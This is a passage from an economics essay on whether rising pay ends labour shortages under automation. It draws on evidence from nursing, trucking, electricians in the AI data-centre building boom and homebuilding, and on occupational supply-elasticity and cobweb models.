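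An elasticity of 0.1 cannot describe the long run. Under the formula, nurses would earn an eleventh of the value of their work. A hospital that held pay so low would lose staff year after year, and managers presumably know this. In *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?* (2014), Matsudaira found almost the opposite result for nurse aides. When California set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes, understaffed homes had to hire more aides than other homes did, but they did not have to raise their relative pay. Aides need much less training than nurses, which may explain some of the difference.

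### American truck drivers

The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, has reported a driver shortage since at least 2005 and put it at 60,800 drivers in 2018. A new driver needs only a few weeks' training, so slow adjustment doesn't easily explain a shortage that lasts well over a decade.

Burks and Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?*, examined two large government surveys of pay and employment. They found that the market for drivers was often tight but otherwise resembled those for most other manual occupations. People moved in and out of truck driving freely. They saw no reason why the supply of drivers should not respond to pay, given enough time.

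The trucking association's chief economist, Bob Costello, replied that Burks and Monaco had misunderstood the claim. He argued that the shortage was mostly in long-distance work for hire, and that many applicants failed to meet the carriers' standards. Burks and Monaco had themselves noted that this segment had persistent problems that figures for all drivers do not show. Staff turnover at large carriers in this segment has often been around 90% a year, so a firm with 1,000 drivers has to hire about 900 a year just to stay the same size.

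*When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* (2023), which Burks and Monaco later wrote with Kildegaard and Miller, treats that turnover as a choice. A carrier can pay enough to keep its drivers, or it can pay less and keep recruiting and training new ones. If training is cheap, the second policy may cost less. A carrier that chooses it will always have empty seats and complain of a shortage, even in a market with plenty of drivers. Its job advertisements are therefore poor evidence that the market has failed to correct a shortage.

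### When governments and insurers set pay

Employers cannot freely set pay for much of the work that is hard to automate, such as nursing, teaching and home care. Hirsch and colleagues left the German public sector out of their study because a central authority sets its wages. In Arrow and Capron's model, k, the speed at which pay responds to a shortage, is then zero until the next pay review.

Public insurance can also keep private firms from raising pay when workers are scarce. A home care agency might receive $24 from the insurer for each hour of care and spend $8 of it on travel, training and administration, which leaves at most $16 for the carer. If a nearby warehouse raises its hourly pay from $15 to $18, the agency will lose carers. It cannot raise its prices to fund higher pay, however long its waiting list is, because the insurer sets them. The shortage continues until the insurer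 pays more or the agency finds savings.

Evidence from English hospitals suggests that patients can be harmed when pay does not rise where nurses are scarce. The National Health Service pays nurses on a national scale that varies little between regions, although other employers pay far more in some places than in others. *Can Pay Regulation Kill?* (Propper and Van Reenen, 2010) found that where pay outside the hospital was 10% higher, the death rate among patients admitted with heart attacks was about 7% higher. Propper and Van Reenen attribute this to hospitals in expensive areas struggling to attract and keep good nurses. A hospital that relies on temporary or less experienced staff can appear fully staffed and still have a shortage.

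Pay scales can allow for scarcity. Norway set teachers' pay nationally, but for some years the government chose to pay about 10% more at northern schools that had struggled to fill posts. The higher pay helped these schools recruit. According to research by Falch that Hirsch and colleagues cite, the short-run recruitment elasticity was around 1.4, the same as for private employers in Hamburg.

Automation means governments must decide more often whether to raise public pay. If private employers become more productive and raise pay by 2% a year, a public pay scale frozen for three years falls about 6% behind. With a supply elasticity of 1, the service then loses about 6% of its workers, although neither its patients nor its own pay has changed. Governments can prevent this by raising the scale regularly, but they have to find the money, and they can delay much longer than a private firm that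 is losing customers.

### Electricians and plumbers in the data-centre boom

Employers of electricians and plumbers are mostly private and free to set pay, so these trades should be a favourable test of the market argument. American technology companies have been building AI data centres rapidly since 2024. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that each megawatt of capacity takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would occupy about 90 electricians for a year. CSIS expects the boom to require between 63,000 and 140,000 additional skilled workers by 2030.

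Pay in these trades has risen faster than pay elsewhere. *The economy's thirst for data centers is using up workers homebuilders need* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the consulting firm KPMG's analysis of federal data for the 12 states with the most data-centre construction. Weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in those states rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% a year across all industries nationwide. Over two years the difference comes to roughly 6%. In Arrow and Capron's model, pay growth 3 percentage points faster than elsewhere implies a gap of 3% if k is 1 and 12% if k is 0.25, but nobody has a good estimate of k for these trades.

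The raises went mainly to workers who do not build homes. In the first quarter of 2026, pay was up 6.7% from a year earlier at non-residential electrical contractors, but only 2.6% at residential ones. KPMG found that the gap between the two was the widest since at least 2000. The difference can be larger for workers who change jobs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) estimates that pay is up to 30% higher on data-centre projects than on typical construction jobs.

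Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Osmonbekov that developers also offer overtime and cover travel, meals and housing for workers from other parts of the country. Labour costs matter little to them compared with what they expect to earn by opening sooner, so higher wages reduce their demand for workers only slightly.

Other pay data are less dramatic. Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* used payroll records from more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses. Workers in seven trades earned a median of $5,634 a month in counties with many AI data centres, about 7% more than elsewhere, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Hotspots Boost Skilled Trade Pay*. Pay in some of these counties may have been higher before the first data centre arrived. Payscale's *Are AI data centers fueling wage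 growth in construction jobs?* found that basic pay rose nationally over twelve months by 5.6% for plumbers but only 3.6% for heating and cooling mechanics, whom data centres badly need. Construction schedulers had the largest rise, 17.6%. Basic pay excludes the overtime and allowances that Simonson describes.

### Why homebuilders report shortages

Employment has shifted in the same direction as pay. Residential contractors lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, while contractors who work on data centres, factories and offices gained 80,600, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Osmonbekov. In a September 2026 survey by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), an average of 47% of homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades, up from 42% in April 2025. That was more than at any time in the building boom of 2004 to 2006, even though builders started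 over 1.8 million homes a year then and only about 1.36 million in 2025. The NAHB's Paul Emrath pointed to competition from other construction, particularly data centres.

However, the shortage began before the boom. In October 2021, more than 55% of single-family builders reported shortages (NAHB 2021). That survey covered 16 trades, so its result is not directly comparable with the 47%, but it shows that builders can be very short of workers even when AI is not a cause.

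Data centres probably explain only a small part of the fall in homebuilding. Simonson attributes it mostly to high mortgage rates and high house prices relative to incomes. NAHB's *Housing Headwinds Intensify Heading Into 2027* (2026) puts the average 30-year mortgage rate at 7.03% in late September. Residential construction had already lost over 41,000 jobs in 2025, and the National League of Cities' *Building the Skilled Labor Workforce to Facilitate Housing Production* (2026) links those losses to interest rates and affordability. Spending on residential construction was 7.3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to KPMG economist Maleyev (2026).

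The effect of data centres also varies by place. Pro Builder's *Data Centers Have a Mixed Impact on the Housing Market* reports a National Association of Realtors study that found little effect on housing nationally but strong effects in a few areas. The study found no data centres in 92% of counties. Where they cluster, Oxford Economics estimates that construction costs are rising about twice as fast as they are nationally.

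Builders often blame immigration enforcement for their trouble finding workers. In a September 2026 survey by John Burns Research and Consulting, nearly two thirds said it was affecting their workforce, up from 13% a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., *Two-thirds of builders say immigration enforcement is gutting their workforce*, 2026). Some raised the subject unprompted when the firm asked about construction times (Peck, *Homebuilders say they struggle to find workers amid ICE crackdowns*, 2026). The NAHB's chairman said raids also keep legally authorised workers away from building sites. A White House spokesperson replied that the authorities were not arresting people in the country legally, and that there was no shortage of Americans to do the work.

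Comparing trades helps separate the effects of immigration enforcement from those of data centres. Peck reports that immigrants are 57% of drywall installers and 53% of roofers, compared with about 26% of all construction workers. Data centres compete mainly for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists. A shortage of roofers is thus more likely to come from enforcement, and a shortage of electricians from data centres. The survey average of 47% combines both effects.

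### Whether the shortage ended or moved

Data-centre developers have largely raised pay, as the market argument says employers should when workers are scarce, and workers have come, some of them from homebuilding. Richard Osika, who develops apartment buildings, told Osmonbekov that when a large data-centre project nearby is hiring, the crews that builders were counting on are booked up or leave. But Columbia Gorge News quotes a man named Brady as saying that many people moved from housing to data centres because the housing market was weak. If he is right, the data centres gave work to people who might otherwise have had none.

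The employment figures do not show how many workers moved from residential to non-residential contractors. Residential contractors lost 27,800 jobs while non-residential contractors added 80,600, so even if every lost job meant that a worker had moved, those workers would fill only about a third of the new jobs. But these are net changes, and residential contractors could have lost many more electricians to data centres and replaced them with less experienced people.

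Pay at residential electrical contractors rose by 2.6%, while pay across the economy had been rising by about 4%. If builders were short of electricians and could afford to compete for them, they should have raised pay roughly as fast as the data-centre contractors. But builders whose customers face 7% mortgages cannot easily charge more for a house, so they offer what they can, fail to fill the posts and report a shortage.

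In places with many data centres, higher pay for electricians most likely moved a good part of the shortage to homebuilders. The electricians went to the customers who would pay most for them, which does not establish whether the shift was worthwhile. Home buyers bear part of the cost. The Home Builders Institute estimates, in a report cited by the National League of Cities, that a lack of workers adds about two months to building times and $1,300 a month to the carrying cost of each home under construction.

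New electricians would ease the shortage for both kinds of employer. NAHB's *Young Adults Report More Interest in the Construction Trades* (2026) suggests that higher pay and publicity may be increasing young people's interest somewhat. But an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who began one in 2024 because of the boom will not qualify before 2028. Until then, most of the extra labour has to come from longer hours, other regions and other employers.

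### When workers leave and pay does not rise

KPMG also reported that immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce in many American counties between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the price of new homes of a given quality rose by 12% to 17% in those counties and builders completed fewer homes, but construction wages did not rise.

The finding appears to come from Howard, Wang and Zhang's *How Do Labor Shortages Affect Residential Construction and Housing Affordability?* (2024). They studied Secure Communities, a programme under which the federal government checked fingerprints from local police arrests against immigration records. The programme reached counties at different times, so Howard, Wang and Zhang could compare counties that had joined with those that had not yet joined. This comparison matters because the housing crash reduced building nearly everywhere during the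 same period.

Howard, Wang and Zhang found that American-born workers also lost work, whereas the market argument predicts that they would have taken the vacant jobs at higher pay. Building a house requires several trades in sequence, so if a builder cannot find labourers to frame the walls, the electrician has nothing to wire. With fewer labourers, builders completed fewer houses and needed fewer skilled workers to finish them. Average pay in construction stayed flat, while buyers paid more for houses.

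## How many workers move for higher pay

Raising pay restores the supply of workers only if enough people are able and willing to do the work at the new rate. The supply elasticity, which measures how strongly the number of workers responds to pay, varies widely across occupations. A 10% raise might increase the number of salespeople by nearly 30% but the number of doctors by only about 3%. Two recent studies estimate these differences, one with German data and the other with American data. Both find that the jobs displaced workers can most easily move into are often being automated too.

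### How a worker chooses an occupation

Böhm and colleagues, whose elasticities appeared in the earlier table, start from one worker's decision. She already has an occupation, i, and compares it with all the others. To her, the value of working in occupation j is

value of j = θ × pay in j − cost of moving from i to j + personal taste for j

Pay enters the model as a logarithm, so a 10% raise counts the same in a low-paid occupation as in a well-paid one. The number θ (theta) measures how much pay matters relative to taste. The cost of moving covers learning new tasks, meeting licensing rules and any other barrier, and it depends on both the old occupation and the new one. A nurse can become a care assistant far more easily than a claims handler can become a nurse. Two claims handlers with the same options may choose differently because one likes working with patients. Each worker takes the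 occupation with the highest value, which is usually her current one.

If tastes follow a standard statistical pattern, the extreme-value distribution, then across all workers who start in i,

share moving to j = exp(θ × pay in j − cost from i to j) ÷ sum of the same term over all occupations

When pay in an occupation rises by 1%, the share of workers in another occupation who move there within five years rises by about θ × share × (1 − share) percentage points. Böhm and colleagues estimate θ at about 4.8. A 1% raise would therefore increase a share of 10% to about 10.43%, and a share of 1% to about 1.05%.

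### What job switches reveal

The researchers can therefore infer elasticities from the moves people already make. If many shop workers become warehouse workers, many others are probably close to doing the same, and a small raise in warehouse pay will persuade some of them. If hardly any become pharmacists, a small raise in pharmacists' pay will not change that. The researchers do not need to know whether people stay away because they lack a licence, the skills or the interest.

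Böhm and colleagues used a 2% sample of German social security records. They counted how many men aged 25 to 59 working full time in West Germany moved between each pair of 120 occupations over five-year periods from 1975 to 1984. To find an occupation's supply elasticity, they added up the responses of workers from every starting point, including those already in the occupation, since a raise also persuades some of them to stay.

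A simple case shows how the sum works. Suppose arrivals equal departures, and the arrivals come in tiny shares from many other occupations. If s is the share of workers still in the occupation after five years, then

supply elasticity ≈ θ × (1 − s²)

| Workers still there after five years | Approximate supply elasticity |
|---|---|
| 97% | 0.3 |
| 75% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.6 |

Job switches show only which occupations are more responsive than others. To estimate θ, which sets the size of the response, Böhm and colleagues had to compare changes in pay with changes in employment. But pay can fall because more people want to do the work, which would make it look as if lower pay attracts workers. The researchers therefore looked for pay changes caused by shifts in employers' demand. They used surveys from around 1980 to identify occupations that consisted mainly of routine and manual tasks, for which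 demand fell over the following decades. Comparing these with analytical occupations gave the estimate of 4.8.

The estimate has a standard error of 1.3, so it is consistent with an average supply elasticity anywhere between about 1 and 3. A second method, based on how switching rates changed when pay changed, gave a θ of 4.0 but was even less precise.

### Which occupations respond

The average elasticity of 2.1 hides large differences, though about four fifths of the occupations lie between 1.4 and 2.9.

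| Occupation | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|
| Doctors, dentists, vets and pharmacists | 0.3 |
| Health and property insurance specialists | 1.4 |
| Plasterers | 2.1 |
| Salespeople | 2.9 |
| Nursery teachers and child nurses | 3.8 |

The researchers estimated these figures from job switches before 1985, then tested them against employment growth between 1985 and 2010. For each 1% rise in pay, employment grew by about 1.7% in the less responsive half of occupations and by about 3.7% in the more responsive half. Pay for doctors and pharmacists who stayed in their occupation grew by more than 5% a year, one of the fastest rates of any group, yet the number of doctors and pharmacists grew little.

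Nursery teachers' strong response to pay is surprising, because people often assume that workers in teaching and care respond weakly. However, the sample contains only men, and the few men who worked in nurseries may have moved in and out more readily than the women who held most of the jobs. The method also mainly captures people who change occupation in mid-career. It does not count students who go straight from school into medicine, so an elasticity of 0.3 may understate how many doctors a country could gain by making medicine more attractive to school-leavers.

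### Pay in the occupation and pay elsewhere

All the elasticities in the table are own-pay elasticities, which measure how the number of workers in an occupation responds to a change in its own pay when pay elsewhere stays the same. A cross-pay elasticity measures how that number responds to a change in another occupation's pay. For instance, if warehouses raise pay, home care loses workers even though its own pay has not changed.

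In this model, if every occupation raises pay by 10%, nobody has a new reason to move. An occupation's own-pay elasticity therefore equals minus the sum of its cross-pay elasticities with all the others.

For the typical pair of occupations, a 10% raise in one reduces employment in the other by only about 0.05%. Most of the response comes from a few closely related occupations. When pay for social work teachers and wardens of residential homes rises by 1%, the number of nursery teachers falls by about 2.2%. If only nurseries raise pay by 1%, they gain 3.8% more staff, but if pay in those social work jobs also rises by 1%, they gain only about 1.6%.

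Automation can raise demand for several related occupations at once. If hospitals, care homes and schools all raise pay to attract the same people, each will gain fewer workers than its own-pay elasticity suggests, because that elasticity assumes pay elsewhere stays the same.

### The German projection

Böhm and colleagues also used the model to project how automation will change pay and employment after 2022. They recalculated the elasticities for 126 occupations from job switches between 2012 and 2021, this time including women, part-time workers and eastern Germans. Experts had estimated in 2022 what share of each occupation's tasks existing technology could replace. The researchers assumed that demand would fall for occupations with a high share and rise for those with a low share.

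In the projection, pay in health and education rises but employment there grows little, while computing and construction gain workers. The share of all German workers in IT consulting and sales grows from 0.95% to 1.15% in ten years, as people move in from business planning, office work and electrical engineering. Building firms recruit machine operators and warehouse workers, so construction adjusts much as supporters of the market argument expect.

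Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2026) conclude in *Automation will continue to displace workers*, a summary for policymakers, that health and education lack qualified people rather than sufficient pay. They recommend more places on nursing and teaching courses and easier routes to qualification. This follows from the low elasticities, but the model contains no vacancies, because pay rises until every employer who still wants a worker has one. Where a government holds pay down, the same lack of qualified people would leave posts unfilled.

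The researchers set the projection's average change in demand to zero, so the less automatable occupations gain by construction. If automation reduced demand for every kind of work, demand for doctors might fall less than for others, and the projection would still show it rising. The researchers also assumed that the changes would vary between occupations as much as they did from 1985 to 2010. The projection is therefore better evidence about which occupations will adjust through pay and which through employment than about how many jobs either group will have.

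The experts also made their estimates before language models were widely used. IZA's *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025) repeats the prediction that computing jobs will grow, but this is one of its less secure results because AI now does much of the analytical work that made those jobs hard to automate.

Some of the projected moves look implausible. Over ten years, 11% of medical laboratory workers move into medicine and dentistry, and fewer than 1% into nursing. The 11% figure may be based on moves by qualified doctors who spent some time in a laboratory post. An ordinary technician could not practise as a doctor without a medical degree, however much doctors earned.

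### When automation hits neighbouring occupations together

Displaced workers move most easily to jobs that resemble their old ones. But machines that can do the old job can often do similar ones too, so the workers with the most reason to leave may have few good jobs to move to.

In Germany between 1985 and 2010, demand for drivers fell, but it also fell in the occupations they could most easily enter, such as driving trains, so few left and their pay dropped sharply. Demand for general assistants rose while it fell in similar occupations, so people moved in and employment grew more than the rise in demand alone would have caused.

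This pattern can make workers look less responsive to pay than they are. Böhm and colleagues got a θ of 1.8 from a simple comparison of pay and employment that ignored pay in other occupations, and 4.2 when they included it. Workers did care about pay, but pay in the jobs they could move to was often changing in the same direction as their own.

In the projection, pay for German machine operators falls by 1.25% a year relative to other workers. About 0.9 percentage points of this comes from lower demand for operators. The rest comes from changes in other occupations, including metalworking, where workers are also looking for new jobs. Some operators move into building or driving, but only after their pay has fallen far enough to make switching to such a different occupation worthwhile.

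### Measuring the distance between jobs

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, reaches a similar conclusion for the United States by comparing the skills that jobs require. Fan used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations' tasks and requirements, and reduced about 200 ratings per occupation to the shares of the work that depend on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. Two occupations are close if their shares are similar. Fan then asked ChatGPT whether AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help.

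| Occupation | Cognitive | Manual | Interpersonal | Tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 86% |
| Electrical engineers | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 71% |
| Chief executives | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Textile machine operators | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 2% |

An economist who loses her job to AI could look for similar work in electrical engineering, but AI could do most of that work too. Nursing is safer from AI but less similar to her old job. A chief executive's job is similar and fairly safe, but few people can get one.

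The measure is crude. It places economists and electrical engineers close together, although neither could do the other's job without years of study. It also does not directly account for licences. Data on job switches reflect such barriers better, because people who lack a required licence do not make the switch.

Fan used changes in American employment and pay between 1980 and 2000, as machines and software spread, to estimate how easily people move between occupations. Assuming that all occupations are equally far apart, Fan estimated a supply elasticity of 3.1. After allowing for differences in distance, Fan estimated an elasticity of only 1.1 for moves that require a different kind of skill. For moves that require the same kind of skill, the elasticity was 4.8 for cognitive work, 4.4 for interpersonal work and 2.1 for manual work.

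### How much of a change in demand ends up in pay

Suppose demand for an occupation rises so much that, if nobody joined it, pay would go up by 30%. If workers do join, pay rises less. The share of the 30% that remains is

share that ends up in pay = η ÷ (ε + η)

where ε is the supply elasticity and η the demand elasticity, as before. The remaining share, ε ÷ (ε + η), is the same expression as the share of lost workers that higher pay restores.

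Fan finds that 20% to 50% of a change in demand is passed on to pay, averaging about 35% for automation. For the jobs AI is least able to do, the share is 40% to 45%, because displaced office workers often lack the manual or interpersonal skills these jobs need. With Fan's demand elasticity of 1.34, that implies an effective supply elasticity of 1.6 to 2. In the example, pay would rise by 12% to 13.5%.

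The figures for AI are a projection. Fan assumed that AI would affect an occupation's pay as much as earlier automation did for the same share of exposed tasks. The figures do not depend on how many workers AI displaces, but they could be wrong if AI affects a different mix of tasks from the one ChatGPT identified.

Displaced workers also recover little of their lost pay by moving. Where automation has cut an occupation's relative pay by about a third, Fan estimates that its workers recover 20% of the loss by changing occupation. If their pay falls from $60,000 to $40,000, the chance to move is worth an average of about $4,000 a year per worker, including those who stay. For office workers facing a similar loss from AI, the share is about 27%, because cognitive skills transfer more easily than manual ones.

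All these estimates allow decades for people to move. Fan estimates an elasticity of only 0.07 for a single year, but this measures how pay affects the odds of moving between 15 broad groups of occupations, relative to staying put, rather than how it affects the number of workers. If 2% of one group normally move to another each year, a 10% raise in the second group increases that to about 2.01%. The calculation holds expectations about later years constant, so a raise that people expected to last would attract more of them.

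Fan criticises Böhm and colleagues for letting elasticities vary only with the number of people each occupation employs. That seems too harsh, since their elasticities also depend on how many workers move between each pair of occupations. But Böhm and colleagues do assume that a person's taste for one occupation is unrelated to her taste for another. In Fan's model, someone who is good at one analytical job is likely to be good at others. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement about neighbouring occupations is more convincing.

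### Why an average elasticity misleads

A forecast based only on the average supply elasticity will overestimate how many workers return. Suppose two occupations of equal size both have a demand elasticity of 1, but their supply elasticities are 0.3 and 3.9. An occupation with the average supply elasticity, 2.1, would recover 68% of its lost workers, but these two recover 23% and 80%, an average of 51%. The high elasticity cannot make up for the low one because no occupation can recover more than 100% of its lost workers.

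The error is larger if demand is rising mainly in occupations where the supply of workers responds weakly to pay, as the German projection suggests for medicine. It also grows when neighbouring occupations face similar shocks. Fan finds that when automation causes these shocks, they reduce the effective average elasticity in the United States from 3.1 to about 2.5, so the supply of workers responds less than it would to a rise of the same size in demand for one occupation alone.

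### What looser licensing could add

A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work, usually granted after training and an exam. Böhm and colleagues found that supply elasticities are lower in occupations with more certification and regulation, more workers with degrees, and more analytical work. Medicine has all of these characteristics, so the correlation does not show how much of doctors' low elasticity comes from licensing.

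If a reform raised doctors' supply elasticity from 0.3 to 1.4, the figure for insurance specialists, and the demand elasticity was 1, the profession would recover 58% of lost workers instead of 23%. Licensing reform is unlikely to achieve that much, because people would still need years of study before they could do the work and hospitals would hire them.

Looser licensing helps most where people can already do the work but are not allowed to. Suppose 200 nurses who trained abroad are working as care assistants because the authorities do not recognise their diplomas. If the authorities test them and license those who pass, hospitals could gain up to 200 nurses within months. Care homes would lose up to 200 assistants, but assistants are easier to train. The gain would mostly happen once, since later increases would depend on how many more such nurses arrived.

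Governments can also let one occupation do some of another's work, for example by allowing nurses to prescribe common medicines. That reduces the need for doctors but increases the need for nurses, so it helps only if nurses are easier to find. Safety limits both approaches, because some requirements protect patients. Others mainly protect the pay of people who already have a licence. Removing those would bring in more workers and hold pay down, although lower pay would lead a few existing workers to leave.

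### Moving to another region

Workers can also fill a shortage by moving to another area instead of changing occupation. An electrician who moves to a county with many data centres needs no retraining, though she may need a new licence if hers is valid only in her home state. Such moves can end a local shortage, but they do not increase the number of electricians in the country. They help most when one region has a surplus of the workers another region lacks.

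Housing costs can cancel much of a raise. Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 in a town where her rent is $12,000 a year, and a city hospital offers her $66,000. If rent in the city is $17,000, she gains only $1,000 before tax. The hospital's 10% raise will attract nurses as if it were a raise of less than 2% with no change in rent. If more people move to the city and builders cannot add homes quickly, rents rise further and absorb more of the raise. A shortage of electricians can therefore worsen a city's shortage of nurses by slowing homebuilding.

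An employer can get round this by paying for housing, as data-centre developers do. A developer needs each electrician for only a few months or years, and can afford it. But a hospital would have to subsidise a nurse's rent for as long as she stayed, and its existing nurses would probably ask for the same.

Regions can decline together, as similar occupations do. Böhm and colleagues cite research on Brazil by Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, who found that the places and industries workers might move to often suffered the same shocks as the ones they would leave. Researchers who overlook this underestimate how much workers care about pay. A displaced factory worker may stay in her town because the nearest towns have lost their factories too, and might move readily if a better job were nearby.

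### Recruiting from abroad

Immigration can increase the number of trained workers in a country without waiting for anyone there to qualify. Pay differences between countries are often far larger than the raises employers offer at home, so many foreign workers would come if visa limits allowed it. If a country grants 5,000 visas to nurses each year and 8,000 apply, higher pay may increase applications to 12,000, but only 5,000 nurses will arrive unless the government raises the limit.

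Immigration policy can also remove workers, and in the episode that Howard, Wang and Zhang studied, American-born workers did not replace the construction workers who were lost. But construction pay had not risen, so this does not show how many would have taken the jobs for higher pay.

Foreign recruitment has limits even without a cap on visas. A nurse needs a licence and somewhere to live in the new country, and her old hospital has to replace her. If automation increases demand for nurses in many rich countries at once, those countries will compete for the same nurses. A 10% raise in Germany will attract few nurses from abroad if British and American hospitals raise pay by 10% too.

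## How long the response takes

A shortage of workers can last for years even when higher pay attracts enough people to the occupation. Employers first have to notice that posts are staying empty and raise their offers. People outside the occupation have to hear about the higher pay, and colleges need places for them. Training then takes months or years, and each graduating class is small compared with the existing workforce.

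Suppose a region needs 1,000 nurses and has 900. Normally, about 25 nurses retire each year and 25 graduates replace them. Hospitals take a year to raise pay, colleges take two more years to hire teachers and expand their courses, and the course lasts three years, so the first additional nurse starts work after six years. If colleges expand from 25 places a year to 35, the ten extra graduates a year take another ten years to make up the missing 100. Closing the gap therefore takes sixteen years, of which training accounts for only three.

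Higher pay does little to shorten some of these delays. If nursing colleges already turn away qualified applicants, a bigger raise mostly adds to the number they reject. If the government funded 50 places a year instead of 35, there would be 25 extra graduates a year, who would make up the missing 100 in four years instead of ten.

### How long training takes

American engineers usually need four years for a bachelor's degree. Electricians serve apprenticeships of four or five years, though apprentices do some useful work while they learn. Biomedical scientists take longer. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) puts the median time to a doctorate in the United States at more than five years. About 70% of new graduates then take temporary research jobs as postdocs.

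Postdoctoral posts keep people out of regular jobs for longer, but they create a reserve of trained scientists. The National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) points out that employers can hire from this reserve quickly when demand rises, until the reserve runs out. People can also bring skills from another field, as physicists did when they went into finance because they could not find jobs in physics.

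Engineering firms have fewer such options. Kuehn and Salzman explain that the supply of engineers lags behind demand because the training is intensive and follows a set curriculum. Firms also struggle to find substitutes for engineering skills, so pay can rise considerably before new graduates arrive.

### The cobweb model

A delayed response can turn a shortage into a surplus. In the cobweb model, people choose an occupation based on current pay but join it only years later, when pay may be different. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the creation of NASA in 1958 as an example of a sudden rise in demand for engineers. In the model, no additional engineers can qualify for about four years, so pay jumps and employers complain of shortages. The high pay attracts too many students, and when they graduate, pay falls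 and people complain of a glut. Enrolment then drops, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

In this model, pay always adjusts until employers can hire everyone they want at the going rate, so the "shortage" is really scarcity. If pay rises slowly, as in a dynamic shortage, some jobs also stay unfilled.

Suppose that each new class replaces the whole workforce, and that the number of workers is 10% below its long-run level. With a demand elasticity, η, of 1, pay goes 10% above its long-run level, because that is how far it must rise before employers want 10% fewer workers. If the supply elasticity, ε, is 0.5, the extra pay attracts 5% more people than the occupation needs in the long run. Once they qualify, pay falls 5% below its long-run level, and the next class is 2.5% too small. In general,

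next deviation = −(ε ÷ η) × present deviation

The swings die out only if supply is less elastic than demand. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, the deviations shrink from −10% to +5% and then −2.5%, whereas at 1.5 they grow from −10% to +15% and then −22.5%. On a graph of pay against employment, the successive steps trace a cobweb, which gives the model its name.

A high supply elasticity helps occupations recover lost workers in the earlier formula, which compares the market before and after everyone has adjusted. In the cobweb model it can do harm, because people respond strongly to current pay, which will have changed by the time they qualify.

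*Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply* reports supply elasticities of about 2 to 3 for specific professions. In the basic model, a supply elasticity of 2.5 and a demand elasticity of 1 would turn a 10% shortfall into a 25% surplus and then a 62.5% shortfall. No real profession behaves like this, so the model must leave out something that limits the swings.

### Why real swings are smaller

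Most workers in an occupation stay from one year to the next, so most of a shortfall persists too. If careers last 40 years and training takes four, only about a tenth of the workforce changes during one training period.

Take the 10% shortfall again, with a supply elasticity of 1.5, which now measures how the size of an entering class responds to pay. The class that enters is 15% larger than normal but makes up only a tenth of the workforce. The new deviation is 0.9 × (−10%) + 0.1 × 15%, or −7.5%. If r is the share of the workforce replaced in one training period,

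next deviation = (1 − r × (1 + ε ÷ η)) × present deviation

| Years since the start | Whole workforce replaced, ε = 0.5 | Whole workforce replaced, ε = 1.5 | A tenth replaced, ε = 0.5 | A tenth replaced, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10% | −10% | −10% | −10% |
| 4 | +5% | +15% | −8.5% | −7.5% |
| 8 | −2.5% | −22.5% | −7.2% | −5.6% |
| 12 | +1.3% | +33.8% | −6.1% | −4.2% |

With gradual replacement, the swings disappear but the shortage lasts much longer. Half of it remains after about ten years at the higher elasticity and after about seventeen years at the lower one.

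This damping is weaker if new graduates compete mainly with one another. Employers may not see a 22-year-old engineer as a substitute for a 50-year-old one, and each year's graduates are an entirely new group. Starting pay and class sizes could then swing widely while the total number of engineers hardly changed.

Immigration also makes the cycles shorter and the changes in pay smaller. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. Employers can now bring in engineers within a year.

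### Whether students look ahead

The swings would also be smaller if students based their choice on the pay they expected at graduation instead of pay today. In the simplest case, where each class replaces the whole workforce, students with perfect foresight would know that a large class would drive pay down, so just enough of them would enter to end the shortage after one training period without a glut.

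Richard Freeman developed the case that students do not look ahead. *Legal Cobwebs* (1975) applied a cobweb model to American lawyers, and *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976) did the same for engineers between 1948 and 1972. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis of engineers and extended it to 1986. The model tracked first-year enrolment closely. Enrolment depended on research and development spending and on engineers' starting salaries relative to the median income of college graduates.

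This is good evidence that students respond to pay, but weaker evidence that they are short-sighted. High pay today often means high pay in four years, because the cause may last, so far-sighted students would also be more likely to choose engineering when current pay was high. To tell the two kinds of student apart, researchers need to know whether entrants consider factors that current pay does not reflect, such as a large number of students already on the course.

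Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built a model in which they do. It consists of four relationships:

1. Engineers' pay depends on how many engineers there are and on what shifts demand, such as research spending.
2. The number of new students depends on the career earnings they expect, on the attractions of other professions and on the previous year's entry.
3. The number of engineers equals last year's number, minus those who left, plus those who joined.
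4. Expected career earnings are the sum of future pay in engineering, with pay in distant years counting for less.

In this model, when many students are already enrolled, others are less likely to enter, because they will all compete for jobs later. According to the National Research Council, which describes an earlier version of the work, Ryoo and Rosen tried assuming that students base their expectations on actual future pay, on past pay, on both, or only on current pay, as in the cobweb model. They concluded that students look ahead, so the supply of engineers swings less than the cobweb model predicts. They also found that enrolment is very sensitive to career prospects, so they agree with Freeman that students respond strongly to economic rewards.

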